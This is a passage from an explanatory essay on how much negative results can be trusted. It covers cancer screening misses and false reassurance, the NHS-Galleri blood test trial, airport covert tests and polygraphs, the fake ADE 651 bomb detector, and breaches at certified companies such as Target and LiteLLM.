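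In the reviews that Petticrew and colleagues collected, the false negative rate ranged from 6% to 34% for breast X-rays and from 5% to 58% for cervical smears, partly because researchers calculated it in different ways. Those reviews date from the 1990s, and many cervical programmes have since switched to testing first for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers.

*The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (Barnett, Weller and colleagues, 2018) describes the record of an older bowel cancer test that looks for hidden blood in stool. In the Scottish and English pilot programmes, interval cancers made up between 30% and 50% of all bowel cancers in the screened population. The test's miss rate was lower than that, because some of those cancers developed after the test. Britain was replacing the older test with a newer stool test when the paper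 was written.

### Re-reading old smears

In a smear test, a nurse or doctor takes cells from the cervix, and a screener examines them under a microscope. One slide can hold 50,000 to 300,000 cells, and only a few of them may be abnormal. Some errors happen before the screener starts, because the sample came from the wrong place or contained too few cells. Petticrew and colleagues report a growing acceptance that at least 5% of abnormal smears will always be missed, and that trying to catch them would produce more false alarms.

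At the Kent and Canterbury Hospitals in England, staff re-examined 91,000 smears after a lapse in the laboratory's performance and found abnormalities on 2,200 of them. That is 2.4% of all the smears re-examined, most of which had no abnormalities to find, so it isn't a miss rate. Eight women had died and 30 had undergone hysterectomies for cancerous or precancerous changes. An independent review concluded that the failures had caused unnecessary suffering and reduced public confidence in the service.

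Re-reading slides also makes the original screeners look worse than they were. An early review of re-reading exercises reported that 27% to 58% of slides first read as negative needed a different classification. But the second readers usually know they are taking part in a review, and may know that the patient developed cancer or is suing. They may also have more time than a screener on an ordinary day. Some of the abnormalities they find would never have turned into cancer.

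The scandal over CervicalCheck, Ireland's national cervical screening programme, involved the same difficulty. The programme had asked reviewers to re-read the old slides of women who later developed cervical cancer. In more than 200 cases the second reading differed from the first. Most of these women did not learn of the review until 2018, when Vicky Phelan, who was terminally ill, settled a claim against an American laboratory and spoke publicly about it. Gabriel Scally, a public health doctor who led the official inquiry, strongly criticised the failure to tell them. But he did not treat the changed readings as proof that the laboratories were substandard, and he found no reason on quality grounds to stop using the laboratories then under contract.

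In a case brought by Ruth Morrissey, the Irish Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a miss was negligent if no competent screener, taking ordinary care, could have passed the slide as clear. Expert witnesses had said that a screener should pass a slide only with "absolute confidence", and the court treated this as the profession's own standard for reading slides. Some doctors feared that this would make every missed cancer negligent, but a laboratory could still miss a cancer without being at fault, for example because the sample contained no abnormal cells.

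British law did not require perfect screening either, according to Petticrew and colleagues. A patient had to prove a breach of duty, but hospitals tended to settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so the number of settlements is a poor guide to how many misses were negligent.

### Do people who test negative take less care?

False reassurance is much harder to study than missed cancers. Petticrew and colleagues searched 18 databases and screened 6,660 abstracts, but most of the relevant papers they found offered only anecdotes. Eight studies covered the psychological effects of negative results, and only one of them directly examined false negatives.

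That study compared parents of children with Down's syndrome. Mothers who had received a negative result in pregnancy were more likely to blame other people for the outcome and were less accepting of their child than mothers who had declined the test. The effect was small. The study examined how parents adjusted after a missed diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about whether a negative result makes people careless.

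*Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) reviews nine trials that compared people who had tested negative with people who had not been screened. The trials included 55 measures, taken at times from immediately after screening to 11 years later. The measures covered how likely people thought they were to get the disease, how much they worried about it, how healthy they felt, and whether they smoked, drank, exercised or ate well. The differences between the groups were typically small, and few were statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues concluded that false reassurance should not be considered a significant harm of screening.

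That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They report a high risk of bias and say that the measures of behaviour were often not valid. Altman and Bland's warning about "negative" trials applies here too. The review also did not examine how soon people with symptoms see a doctor, which matters most if the test has missed a cancer. And someone who thinks she is at slightly lower risk after a negative result may be right.

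Barnett and colleagues asked about symptoms when they interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who had been diagnosed with bowel cancer within two years of a negative stool test. Most had understood the result as an "all clear". When symptoms began, many blamed their age, a stomach bug or haemorrhoids. They didn't suspect cancer, so they never thought about the test.

The result mattered more to people who did consider cancer. One woman thought she had a fissure, a small tear, and reasoned that the screening would have shown anything worse. Others were already reluctant to see a doctor, and the negative result gave them an excuse to wait. Some said it had contributed to their delay. But Barnett and colleagues found no strong indication that it was the main or only cause, because family holidays and caring for a husband or wife also contributed. Some patients recalled the screening letter's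 instruction to see a doctor if symptoms appeared.

These interviews are good evidence that a negative result can lead some patients to put off seeing a doctor, and they show how this happens, but they can't show how often it happens or how much time people lose. Unscreened patients also put off seeing doctors, and Barnett and colleagues had no group of them for comparison. The patients explained their decisions after learning they had cancer, which may have changed how they remembered those decisions. About half of the people invited agreed to take part, and surgeons could exclude patients who were too ill, so the study may have missed some of those whom delay had harmed most.

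*Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* describes focus groups with people who were still healthy. Some were surprised to learn that a negative result did not guarantee that they were free of cancer. Participants accepted that a negative result could delay someone with symptoms from seeking help, but overall they did not think it would stop them from seeing a doctor if symptoms persisted. Judging by Barnett's patients, this prediction is too optimistic for some people, particularly those who never connect their symptoms with cancer.

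Stronger-looking evidence of delay comes from people who went to a doctor with possible cancer symptoms and learned that they did not have cancer. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* (Renzi and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies of these patients, many of whom later put off seeking help for new or returning symptoms. Some assumed that the harmless explanation still applied, while others felt unsupported and did not want to go back. Some women whose breast symptoms had proved benign felt safe for years, even though women with certain benign biopsy results have two to three times the usual risk of breast cancer. The review is not direct evidence about screening, because these patients had received an explanation for a particular symptom, often from a doctor in person, and a letter sent to someone who feels well may have a weaker effect.

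A delay matters most with a fast-growing tumour. Petticrew and colleagues describe a calculation for a woman whose breast tumour measures 1 cm when screening misses it and doubles in size every two months. She lives another three and a half years if she seeks treatment when she can feel the tumour, at 2 cm, but dies about a year sooner if the negative result persuades her to wait until the next screening round. With a slow-growing tumour, the same delay would probably make no noticeable difference. The calculation shows how false reassurance could make screening worse than no screening for an individual, but nobody had tested it on real patients.

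### Saving lives while missing cancers

A screening programme can reduce deaths while missing many cases. Barnett and colleagues report that screening with the older stool test reduces deaths from bowel cancer, despite the many interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative test and before the next test is due).

Suppose that 100 people in a screened town have bowel cancer. The test finds 60 of them, and early treatment saves ten who would otherwise have died. The 40 it misses are no worse off than if nobody had screened them, unless the negative result makes them delay seeking care. If two of them die because of that delay, the programme still saves a net eight lives. Those two deaths don't show that the programme failed, though the families have a real grievance if someone was careless with the test.

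To find out whether screening works, researchers have to compare deaths among people offered it with deaths among similar people who were not. A randomised trial does this, and its result already includes deaths caused by false reassurance, at least if people in the trial behave as they would in an ordinary programme. A trial can therefore justify offering a test even when nobody has measured the effect of reassurance separately, but it does not make any one person's negative result more reliable.

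### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, looks for DNA that cancer cells have shed into the blood. It can detect many types of cancer, including some with no screening programme. About 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 joined a trial in England. LBC's *Blood test to detect multiple cancers before symptoms appear ‘feasible at scale’* reports that all participants gave blood once a year for three years, but the researchers tested samples from only half of them with Galleri. Both groups could still have the usual NHS screening.

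The test did not reduce diagnoses of late-stage cancer (stages 3 and 4 combined) across 12 types of cancer, although the researchers had hoped it would. The rate in the tested group was 1.03 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14), according to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). The data are therefore compatible with anything from 8% fewer late-stage diagnoses to 14% more.

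The results were better for stage 4, when cancer has usually spread to distant parts of the body. According to NHS-Galleri, the trial's own website, diagnoses at that stage fell by 9% in the first round of testing, 22% in the second and 26% in the third. But stage 3 diagnoses rose. GRAIL (2026) believes that the test caught some cancers at stage 3 that would otherwise have reached stage 4, and that equivalent cancers in the untested group have not yet been found. The researchers plan to check again with another 12 months of data. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, reports that an editorial published alongside the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* concludes that the test isn't ready for population-wide screening.

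The test detected cancer in about one in three people who had it. Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, adds that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer had a false alarm, and that about half of those who tested positive had cancer. These figures roughly fit a group of 10,000 people of whom 150 have cancer. The test would flag 50 of the 150, along with about 50 people without cancer. The other 100 people with cancer would be among the 9,900 who tested negative. A negative result would lower a person's risk of having cancer from about 1.5% to about 1%.

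A single sensitivity figure can also hide differences between cancers. LabMedica's *Multi-Cancer Test Boosts Detection When Added to Standard Screening* reports that in PATHFINDER 2, another study of Galleri, the test detected 69.8% of cancers of 12 especially deadly types but only 39.3% of all cancers. Someone who saw only the higher figure could easily overestimate how much a negative result rules out. A review of 36 studies of such blood tests, summarised by Oncozine, found that sensitivity for early cancers varied and was generally lower than for advanced ones. A negative result is therefore likely to be least informative about the early cancers that screening is meant to find.

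The trial has not yet shown whether Galleri reduces deaths. The researchers expect to examine this in a few years, and they also plan to study anxiety in people who test positive. Their published plans do not mention studying whether people who test negative become slower to report symptoms, or more likely to skip the NHS screening that Galleri is meant to supplement.

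## How much do airport checks and lie-detector tests miss?

Airport screeners look for weapons and bombs, and some government agencies use lie detectors to look for spies. Both targets are much rarer than cancer, and unlike tumours, the people involved try to avoid detection. A bomber may respond to a new bag scanner by hiding his explosive in his shoes. Misses are also harder to count, because nobody finds out when a passenger carries a knife onto a plane and never uses it, whereas doctors eventually diagnose most of the cancers that screening missed.

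### Security theatre

The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theatre" for measures that increase people's feeling of security more than their actual security. A stricter version of his definition, quoted in Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009), covers measures that make people feel safer "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His example is the guard in an office lobby who checks visitors' photo ID, although nobody has explained why having photo ID would mean a visitor is harmless.

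Schneier had often condemned security theatre as a waste, but *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) concedes that making people feel safer has some value. He describes a maternity ward where every baby wears an electronic bracelet that sets off an alarm at the door. Strangers had abducted about 233 American babies in 22 years, a risk of roughly one in 375,000 births. He thinks the bracelets are mainly there to calm mothers, whose fear is much greater than the risk, and that a cheap measure is worth having if it brings their fear closer to the actual risk. He makes a similar point about the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

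This defence holds only while people are more frightened than they need to be. If they are already too confident, more theatre adds to their false assurance. The danger can also grow after theatre has reassured people. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, records an audience member's objection that people would still feel safe and underestimate the new threat.

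### Covert tests at American airports

Undercover testers try to carry fake bombs and banned weapons through airport checkpoints to find out how much screeners catch. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had failed 67 out of 70 such tests, run by the TSA's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

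The figure came from unnamed officials, and others confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The public summary of the investigation, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration [sic] Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), withholds the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results. The department's inspector general told Congress a little more. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, calls the results "disappointing and troubling" and blames the technology, the procedures and human error. He puts the number of airports at eight, not the "dozens" in the news report.

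If the 70 tests were a random sample of similar attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the screeners' detection rate would run from about 1% to 12%. More tests would have narrowed that range but would have been very unlikely to show a good detection rate.

The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The official summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017), mentions vulnerabilities and eight recommendations but gives no rates. If both leaked figures are right, detection improved from about one attempt in 25 to about one in five, but nobody outside the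 government can check whether the two sets of tests were equally hard.

In July 2025 DHS let passengers keep their shoes on at airport checkpoints, ending a rule that followed a 2001 attempt to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in a shoe. Undercover investigators then found that the TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). A passenger who set off no alarm was still cleared, but the check no longer covered her shoes.

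CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS restricted a key finding of that audit to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The inspector general issued his final report in November 2025, and by March 2026 he had received no evidence that anyone had acted on it. DHS and the TSA say they have taken all the recommended steps, and cite more than 1,000 covert tests of their own in support of the policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The number of tests doesn't show how much the checks miss unless the number of failures is also given.

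### Would a real attacker do as well?

The share of attackers who would get through a checkpoint could be lower or higher than a 95% failure rate in covert tests suggests. The tests measure how often screeners miss particular objects, hidden in particular ways by people who know they won't go to prison if caught. An attacker has more reason to be nervous, and he has to obtain a working bomb and avoid police attention before he reaches the airport. On the other hand, he can choose the weakest airport, and he may have spent months planning how to hide one object.

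In 2013 the TSA's administrator defended his screeners by calling the agency's own testers "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. That excuse doesn't fit the 2015 tests well, because Roth told Congress that those testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training".

TSA test results can depend on who does the testing. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared two groups of TSA testers running the same scenarios, one organised by local staff and the other sent by headquarters. Its report, *Aviation Security* (2019), covers about 12,000 tests from the 2017 financial year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018's. At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught the local testers more often, and the difference was larger than the TSA considered acceptable. For checked baggage, the difference was within the TSA's limit.

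GAO's investigators watched the local tests and saw some likely reasons for their higher detection rates. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The TSA had been reporting these higher rates to the White House budget office.

Covert tests also cover only some possible attacks. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through the lanes where pre-approved passengers get lighter screening. Only one of the 30 test scenarios that the agency's Security Operations office planned for 2017 used those lanes. Good results on the other 29 would have been little evidence that those lanes were secure.

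### Does the checkpoint deter attackers?

Even a checkpoint that misses most bombs might prevent attacks, because a group with one bomb and one person willing to carry it may not accept a one-in-five chance of losing both. The TSA's current administrator, David Cummins, points to the record in CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, saying, "We have kept the skies safe."

A record without attacks can't by itself show that checkpoints work, because it would look the same if hardly anyone had attempted one. In the same report, Brian Sullivan, a former federal aviation agent, describes an undercover exercise at a Boston airport five months before September 2001. He says it showed that testers could get "anything" through the checkpoints that the hijackers later used, yet those five months passed without an attack.

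The 2015 leak was a rough test of whether checkpoints deter attackers. It made public that screeners had missed 67 of 70 weapons and fake bombs. If fear of the checkpoint had been the only thing holding many people back, some of them should have tried soon afterwards, but no wave of attacks on American flights followed. This suggests that few people were waiting for an opportunity, or that something else was stopping them. The evidence is weak, since attackers may not have believed the figure, and DHS ordered changes at checkpoints as soon as it learned of the results.

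There is better evidence that checks change attackers' methods. Roth lists the 2001 shoe bomb, a 2006 plot to use liquid explosives, and a bomb with no metal parts that a passenger carried in 2009. The plotters seem to have chosen these methods to get past the checks they expected. Having to use an unusual bomb may have made their task harder, and neither the shoe bomb nor the 2009 bomb brought down its plane. But checks displace attacks as well as deterring them. The attackers who remain will tend to use whatever the inspection covers worst, so a detection rate measured on familiar weapons will overstate the chance of stopping them.

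### Rare targets are easier to miss

Screeners, even honest and attentive ones, also miss a larger share of items when those items are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, partly transparent objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and become readier to answer "nothing there".

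This effect makes it harder to calculate how likely a clean result is to be wrong, because Bayes' theorem takes the base rate and the sensitivity as separate inputs, and here the base rate changes the sensitivity. Suppose an airport measures its screeners' sensitivity on a training set in which half the bags contain a target, and gets 93%. If 1% of real bags contain a target, which is far more than the share that contain bombs, the airport would expect 0.07% of the bags that pass to be dangerous. If the screeners' sensitivity falls to 70% at that base rate, as the volunteers' did, the true share is 0.3%, more than four times as high.

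Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of the misses were slips by volunteers who had got used to pressing the "no" key quickly. When volunteers could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Slips can't be the whole explanation, though, because later studies found the effect in professionals. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found it in radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when the researchers mixed the test images into their ordinary work, but 12% when they read the images as a set in which half the cases had cancer.

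Airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag for the operator to spot. The operator sees these fake threats much more often than real ones, and learns promptly whether she has missed one. Some laboratory evidence supports this approach. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding rare ones afterwards.

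The projected images are planted faults, so the scores apply only to threats that resemble them. The software also tests only the operator, not the X-ray machine. GAO's earlier report *Aviation Security* (2016) found that American airports had failed to submit full results in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA later analysed several months of scores and concluded that the method kept operators vigilant but was of little use for designing their training.

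### Polygraph screening

A polygraph, or lie detector, records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying, but an honest person who is anxious about the test can have responses similar to a liar's. Some American agencies routinely test employees with general questions, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information.

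The US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, was screening employees with polygraph (lie-detector) tests when a committee of scientists reviewed the evidence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concludes that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee based this on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, and expected the tests to be less accurate in real investigations and even less accurate in general screening.

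The committee measured accuracy with an index that equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86, by the National Research Council's calculation. For its main example the committee generously assumed 0.90, and imagined 10,000 employees of whom ten are spies. An examiner can set the threshold for failing low, to catch most of the spies, or high, to spare loyal employees:

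| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies, and it has no better test to sort them out. With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight spies. Before the test, an employee had a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy. If she passes at the high threshold, that chance falls only to about one in 1,245. If she passes at the low threshold, it falls to about one in 4,200, but nearly 1,600 of her loyal colleagues come under suspicion.

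Spies can also prepare for a polygraph test. The committee found that deliberate countermeasures worked under some laboratory conditions, and it worried most about their use by trained, highly motivated spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. One case can't establish a miss rate, but his second pass should have added little reassurance, because a repeated test can miss the same thing for the same reason.

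The committee accepted that polygraphs might deter spies and prompt confessions if employees believe in them, a benefit that depends on the test's reputation rather than its accuracy. But it warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could also lead agencies to relax other precautions, such as repeat background checks and watching for breaches. An agency that did so could end up less safe than one with no polygraph. The Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

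### The bomb detector that detected nothing

The ADE 651 was a swivelling aerial on a hand grip, with no power source and no working electronics. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold it as a long-range explosives detector, and Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on it for use at checkpoints. An English court convicted him of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The device could not detect explosives. Its aerial swung towards cars with bombs in them no more often than towards other cars, so a clean result was no evidence that a car was safe.

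Soldiers kept trusting the device partly because its aerial moved. The aerial swung at the slightest tilt of the hand. A soldier who suspected a car could tilt his hand without meaning to, as people do with dowsing rods, and then feel that the device had confirmed his suspicion. If a search of the car found nothing, he could blame the driver's perfume or dental fillings. Because almost no cars contained bombs, he could use the device for months and find it right about nearly every car he let through. If a bomb got past, the device's supporters could say that the operator had not used it properly.

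A blind trial would have exposed the fraud in an afternoon. Someone hides explosive in one of ten identical boxes, and an operator who doesn't know which one repeatedly tries to find it. But some of the officials who could have insisted on a trial had reasons not to, and an Iraqi general who had defended the device went to prison for corruption over the contracts. Iraq's prime minister did not order the police to stop using it until July 2016, three years after McCormick's conviction, when a truck bomb had killed hundreds of people in Baghdad.

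## Why are certified organisations breached?

Companies that hold other people's data often have to convince customers that they keep it safe. Few customers can inspect a supplier's computers, so they ask for a certificate or an outside report. Yet hackers have broken into some companies within weeks of a clean report.

### What each document covers

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of rules that card companies such as Visa impose on businesses that take card payments. At a large retailer, an outside assessor checks each year whether the business follows them. The assessment covers the systems that handle card data and any connected to them. The retailer traces where its card data goes and proposes a boundary for the assessment, which the assessor is supposed to confirm. If the retailer isolates its tills from the rest of its network, the assessor can leave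 the rest out. A clean result means the assessor found that the retailer was following the rules at the time of the check. It doesn't cover systems outside the boundary or anything the retailer changes afterwards.

A SOC 2 report is more like a financial audit. An accountant examines a company's controls, such as cancelling employees' passwords on the day they leave, and gives reasonable assurance about them. The company chooses which of its services to include. The report must cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

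A clean SOC 2 report doesn't cover services the company excluded or anything that happened after the audit period. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises customers to check whether the report covers the systems they depend on, how old the testing is and what has changed since. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

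In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its computer systems. The company and the testers agree beforehand which systems the testers may attack, by what methods and for how long, often a week or two. The company may forbid them to trick its staff or go through its suppliers. If the testers fail, the company learns that these testers found no way into these systems in the time they had. A real attacker can take months and use a route that the company excluded.

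### Target

In September 2013 an assessor certified that Target, one of the largest American retailers, complied with PCI DSS. Target's finance chief, Mulligan (2014), told the Senate in his testimony, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, that compliance meant meeting about 300 requirements. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach that followed, mainly from press reports and outside experts' analyses.

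Hackers had reportedly stolen login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, by sending it infected emails. Fazio used a free anti-malware program meant for home users, without real-time scanning. The company had access to the edge of Target's network to send bills and contracts. The hackers entered the network on 12 November. Neither Mulligan nor the committee could explain exactly how the hackers got from there to the tills, but by the end of the month they had installed malware on most of the tills. The malware copied card details from a till's memory before the system encrypted them.

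Target's security software reportedly raised urgent alerts on 30 November, and again on 2 and 3 December, as the hackers installed programs to carry the data out. The security team did not act on the alerts, and it had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. Mulligan says staff did evaluate some of the intruders' activity. Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred for staff to review. One alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee thinks staff may have taken it for a false alarm.

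The hackers began sending data out on 2 December. Target did not notice until the Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December, and it removed most of the malware three days later. By then the hackers had taken the details of about 40 million payment cards, and the names, addresses and other personal information of up to 70 million people. The committee adds these to get up to 110 million customers, but at least 12 million people were in both groups, so *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) puts the maximum at 98 million.

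The assessor had certified only the part of the network that handled payment cards. That part included the tills but probably not Fazio's billing system, and it may not have included the names and addresses. If the barrier around the tills was already weak in September, the assessor missed it. If someone weakened it later, the certificate was out of date within about ten weeks. The assessor could check that Target had alarms and people to watch them, but not how those people would judge an alert in November.

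### Non-compliant after the breach

People in the card industry often say that breached companies almost always turn out to have been breaking the rules. If so, it may mean that the rules work and the companies should have followed them.

The Senate committee found several rules that Target may have broken, though the evidence does not prove a violation. One theory is that the hackers moved around the network using a default account that came with a piece of management software, and PCI DSS tells companies to change or remove such accounts. The standard also requires anyone logging in to a payment network remotely to give a second proof of identity besides a password. Target rarely asked this of minor contractors, but Fazio's billing system was not technically part of the payment network, so the rule may not have applied. Another rule requires companies to monitor critical files for changes,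 and the assessor had presumably passed Target on it.

A violation found after a breach is evidence for the standard only if companies that were not breached would have done better under the same scrutiny. With 300 requirements, they might not. Suppose a careful company meets each requirement on 99% of days, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 300 on a given day is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Investigators who checked every requirement would find at least one violation about 95% of the time, whether or not the company had been breached.

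Investigators also know that a breach occurred, just as people re-reading an old smear may know that the patient developed cancer. To remove that advantage, someone could give them records from breached and unbreached companies without revealing which was which.

The finding that a breached company had broken a rule means much more if the rule was specific, the violation let the attackers in, and similar companies that weren't breached broke the rule less often. A default password would qualify if there was proof that the attackers used it and most other retailers had changed theirs. But if a rule requires only "adequate" security and investigators treat any breach as proof that security was inadequate, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

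Even a correct finding that a breached company was non-compliant defends only the standard, and it gives people less reason to trust the certificate. If Target was breaking the rules in November, either it was already breaking them when the assessor passed it in September, or it stopped complying soon afterwards. Customers and banks can see only whether a company has a certificate, not whether it is following the rules today.

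### The allegations against Delve

Some certificates may involve hardly any inspection. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for one of those customers and to have investigated with people from others.

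According to DeepDelver, Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and drafted auditors' conclusions before any independent review. It also allegedly gave customers a public web page listing security measures they didn't have. The page for DeepDelver's own company claimed a penetration test, although the company had only run an automated scan for weaknesses. DeepDelver also says that Delve cut its opening price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a 200-hour penetration test and certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would have been only $30 an hour.

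A leaked spreadsheet led to copies of hundreds of customers' reports. IANS describes an analysis that found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had identically worded conclusions, and one sentence was missing the same word every time.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. It says that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that the company's pre-filled documents are templates for customers to correct. It adds that reports based on the same standards will naturally share wording.

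That last point is somewhat persuasive, because auditors use standard wording on purpose, and a repeated typing error shows that someone copied the text but doesn't show that nobody tested the controls. The allegation that conclusions were written before the testing period ended is more serious, since no auditor could yet have known them. By Delve's own account, customers receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls. The main dispute is whether the auditors then did real tests.

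### Two attacks on LiteLLM

The dispute soon involved LiteLLM, whose software gives programmers a single way to connect to more than 100 AI models. The company stated on its website that it had SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

On 24 March 2026, days after the allegations appeared, hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. The malware stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The hackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its software before each release. They had tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM had not specified which version to use.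 The scanner ran in the same environment as the credentials for publishing new releases, so the tampered version could read them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that researchers later linked a stolen archive from the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

There is no evidence that false paperwork caused the attack. A genuine SOC 2 auditor might have asked how LiteLLM protected its publishing credentials or vetted the outside tools it relied on. But the auditor might have accepted a written policy as a sufficient answer, and could easily have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour.

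LiteLLM then sought certification again, this time with Vanta, a competitor of Delve. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* (2026) announced the new report on 8 September and said that an independent auditor had validated it. On 21 October, hackers used the company's own release system to publish another malicious version. Programmers downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

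In May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental product. Colleagues noticed and flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled that one. In October an attacker used it to obtain an access token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's code repositories, and then took two engineers' tokens. After the March attack LiteLLM had restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company had temporarily loosened this restriction that week so that two engineers could release fixes daily. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and another's to approve it. The release carried a valid digital signature because LiteLLM's own system had built it.

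The September report could have been entirely accurate. LiteLLM relaxed a rule in October, after the report came out, so the auditor couldn't have caught the change. She might have found the exposed key, but only if it fell within her scope and period and she checked that particular key.

LiteLLM had also been through something close to a penetration test. After the March attack, it brought in friendly hackers from Veria Labs to check the application. Dholakia and Jaff reported that, based on the investigation so far, "no unauthenticated attacks" could be made against LiteLLM's main program. On 1 June the company announced a fix for a flaw that let people bypass authentication. If that flaw was already there in March, the investigation had missed it. The October attack used a key to a different product, published two months after Veria Labs' work, and then the engineers' accounts and the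 release system, so it didn't depend on Veria Labs having missed anything in the main program.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

As with cancer screening, a few failures don't settle whether certification works, so the useful comparison is between breach rates with and without it.

Some of the evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies basic precautions such as firewalls, prompt software updates and malware protection. The government promotes it partly by saying that certified organisations make far fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The precautions block many common attacks, which could explain the difference, but organisations that choose to get a certificate may also have been more careful to begin with.

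This selection effect can be large. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that certification has no effect on claims. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, then 1.4% of certified firms will claim each year, compared with 4.2% of the others. The certified firms' claim rate is two-thirds lower only because more of them are careful.

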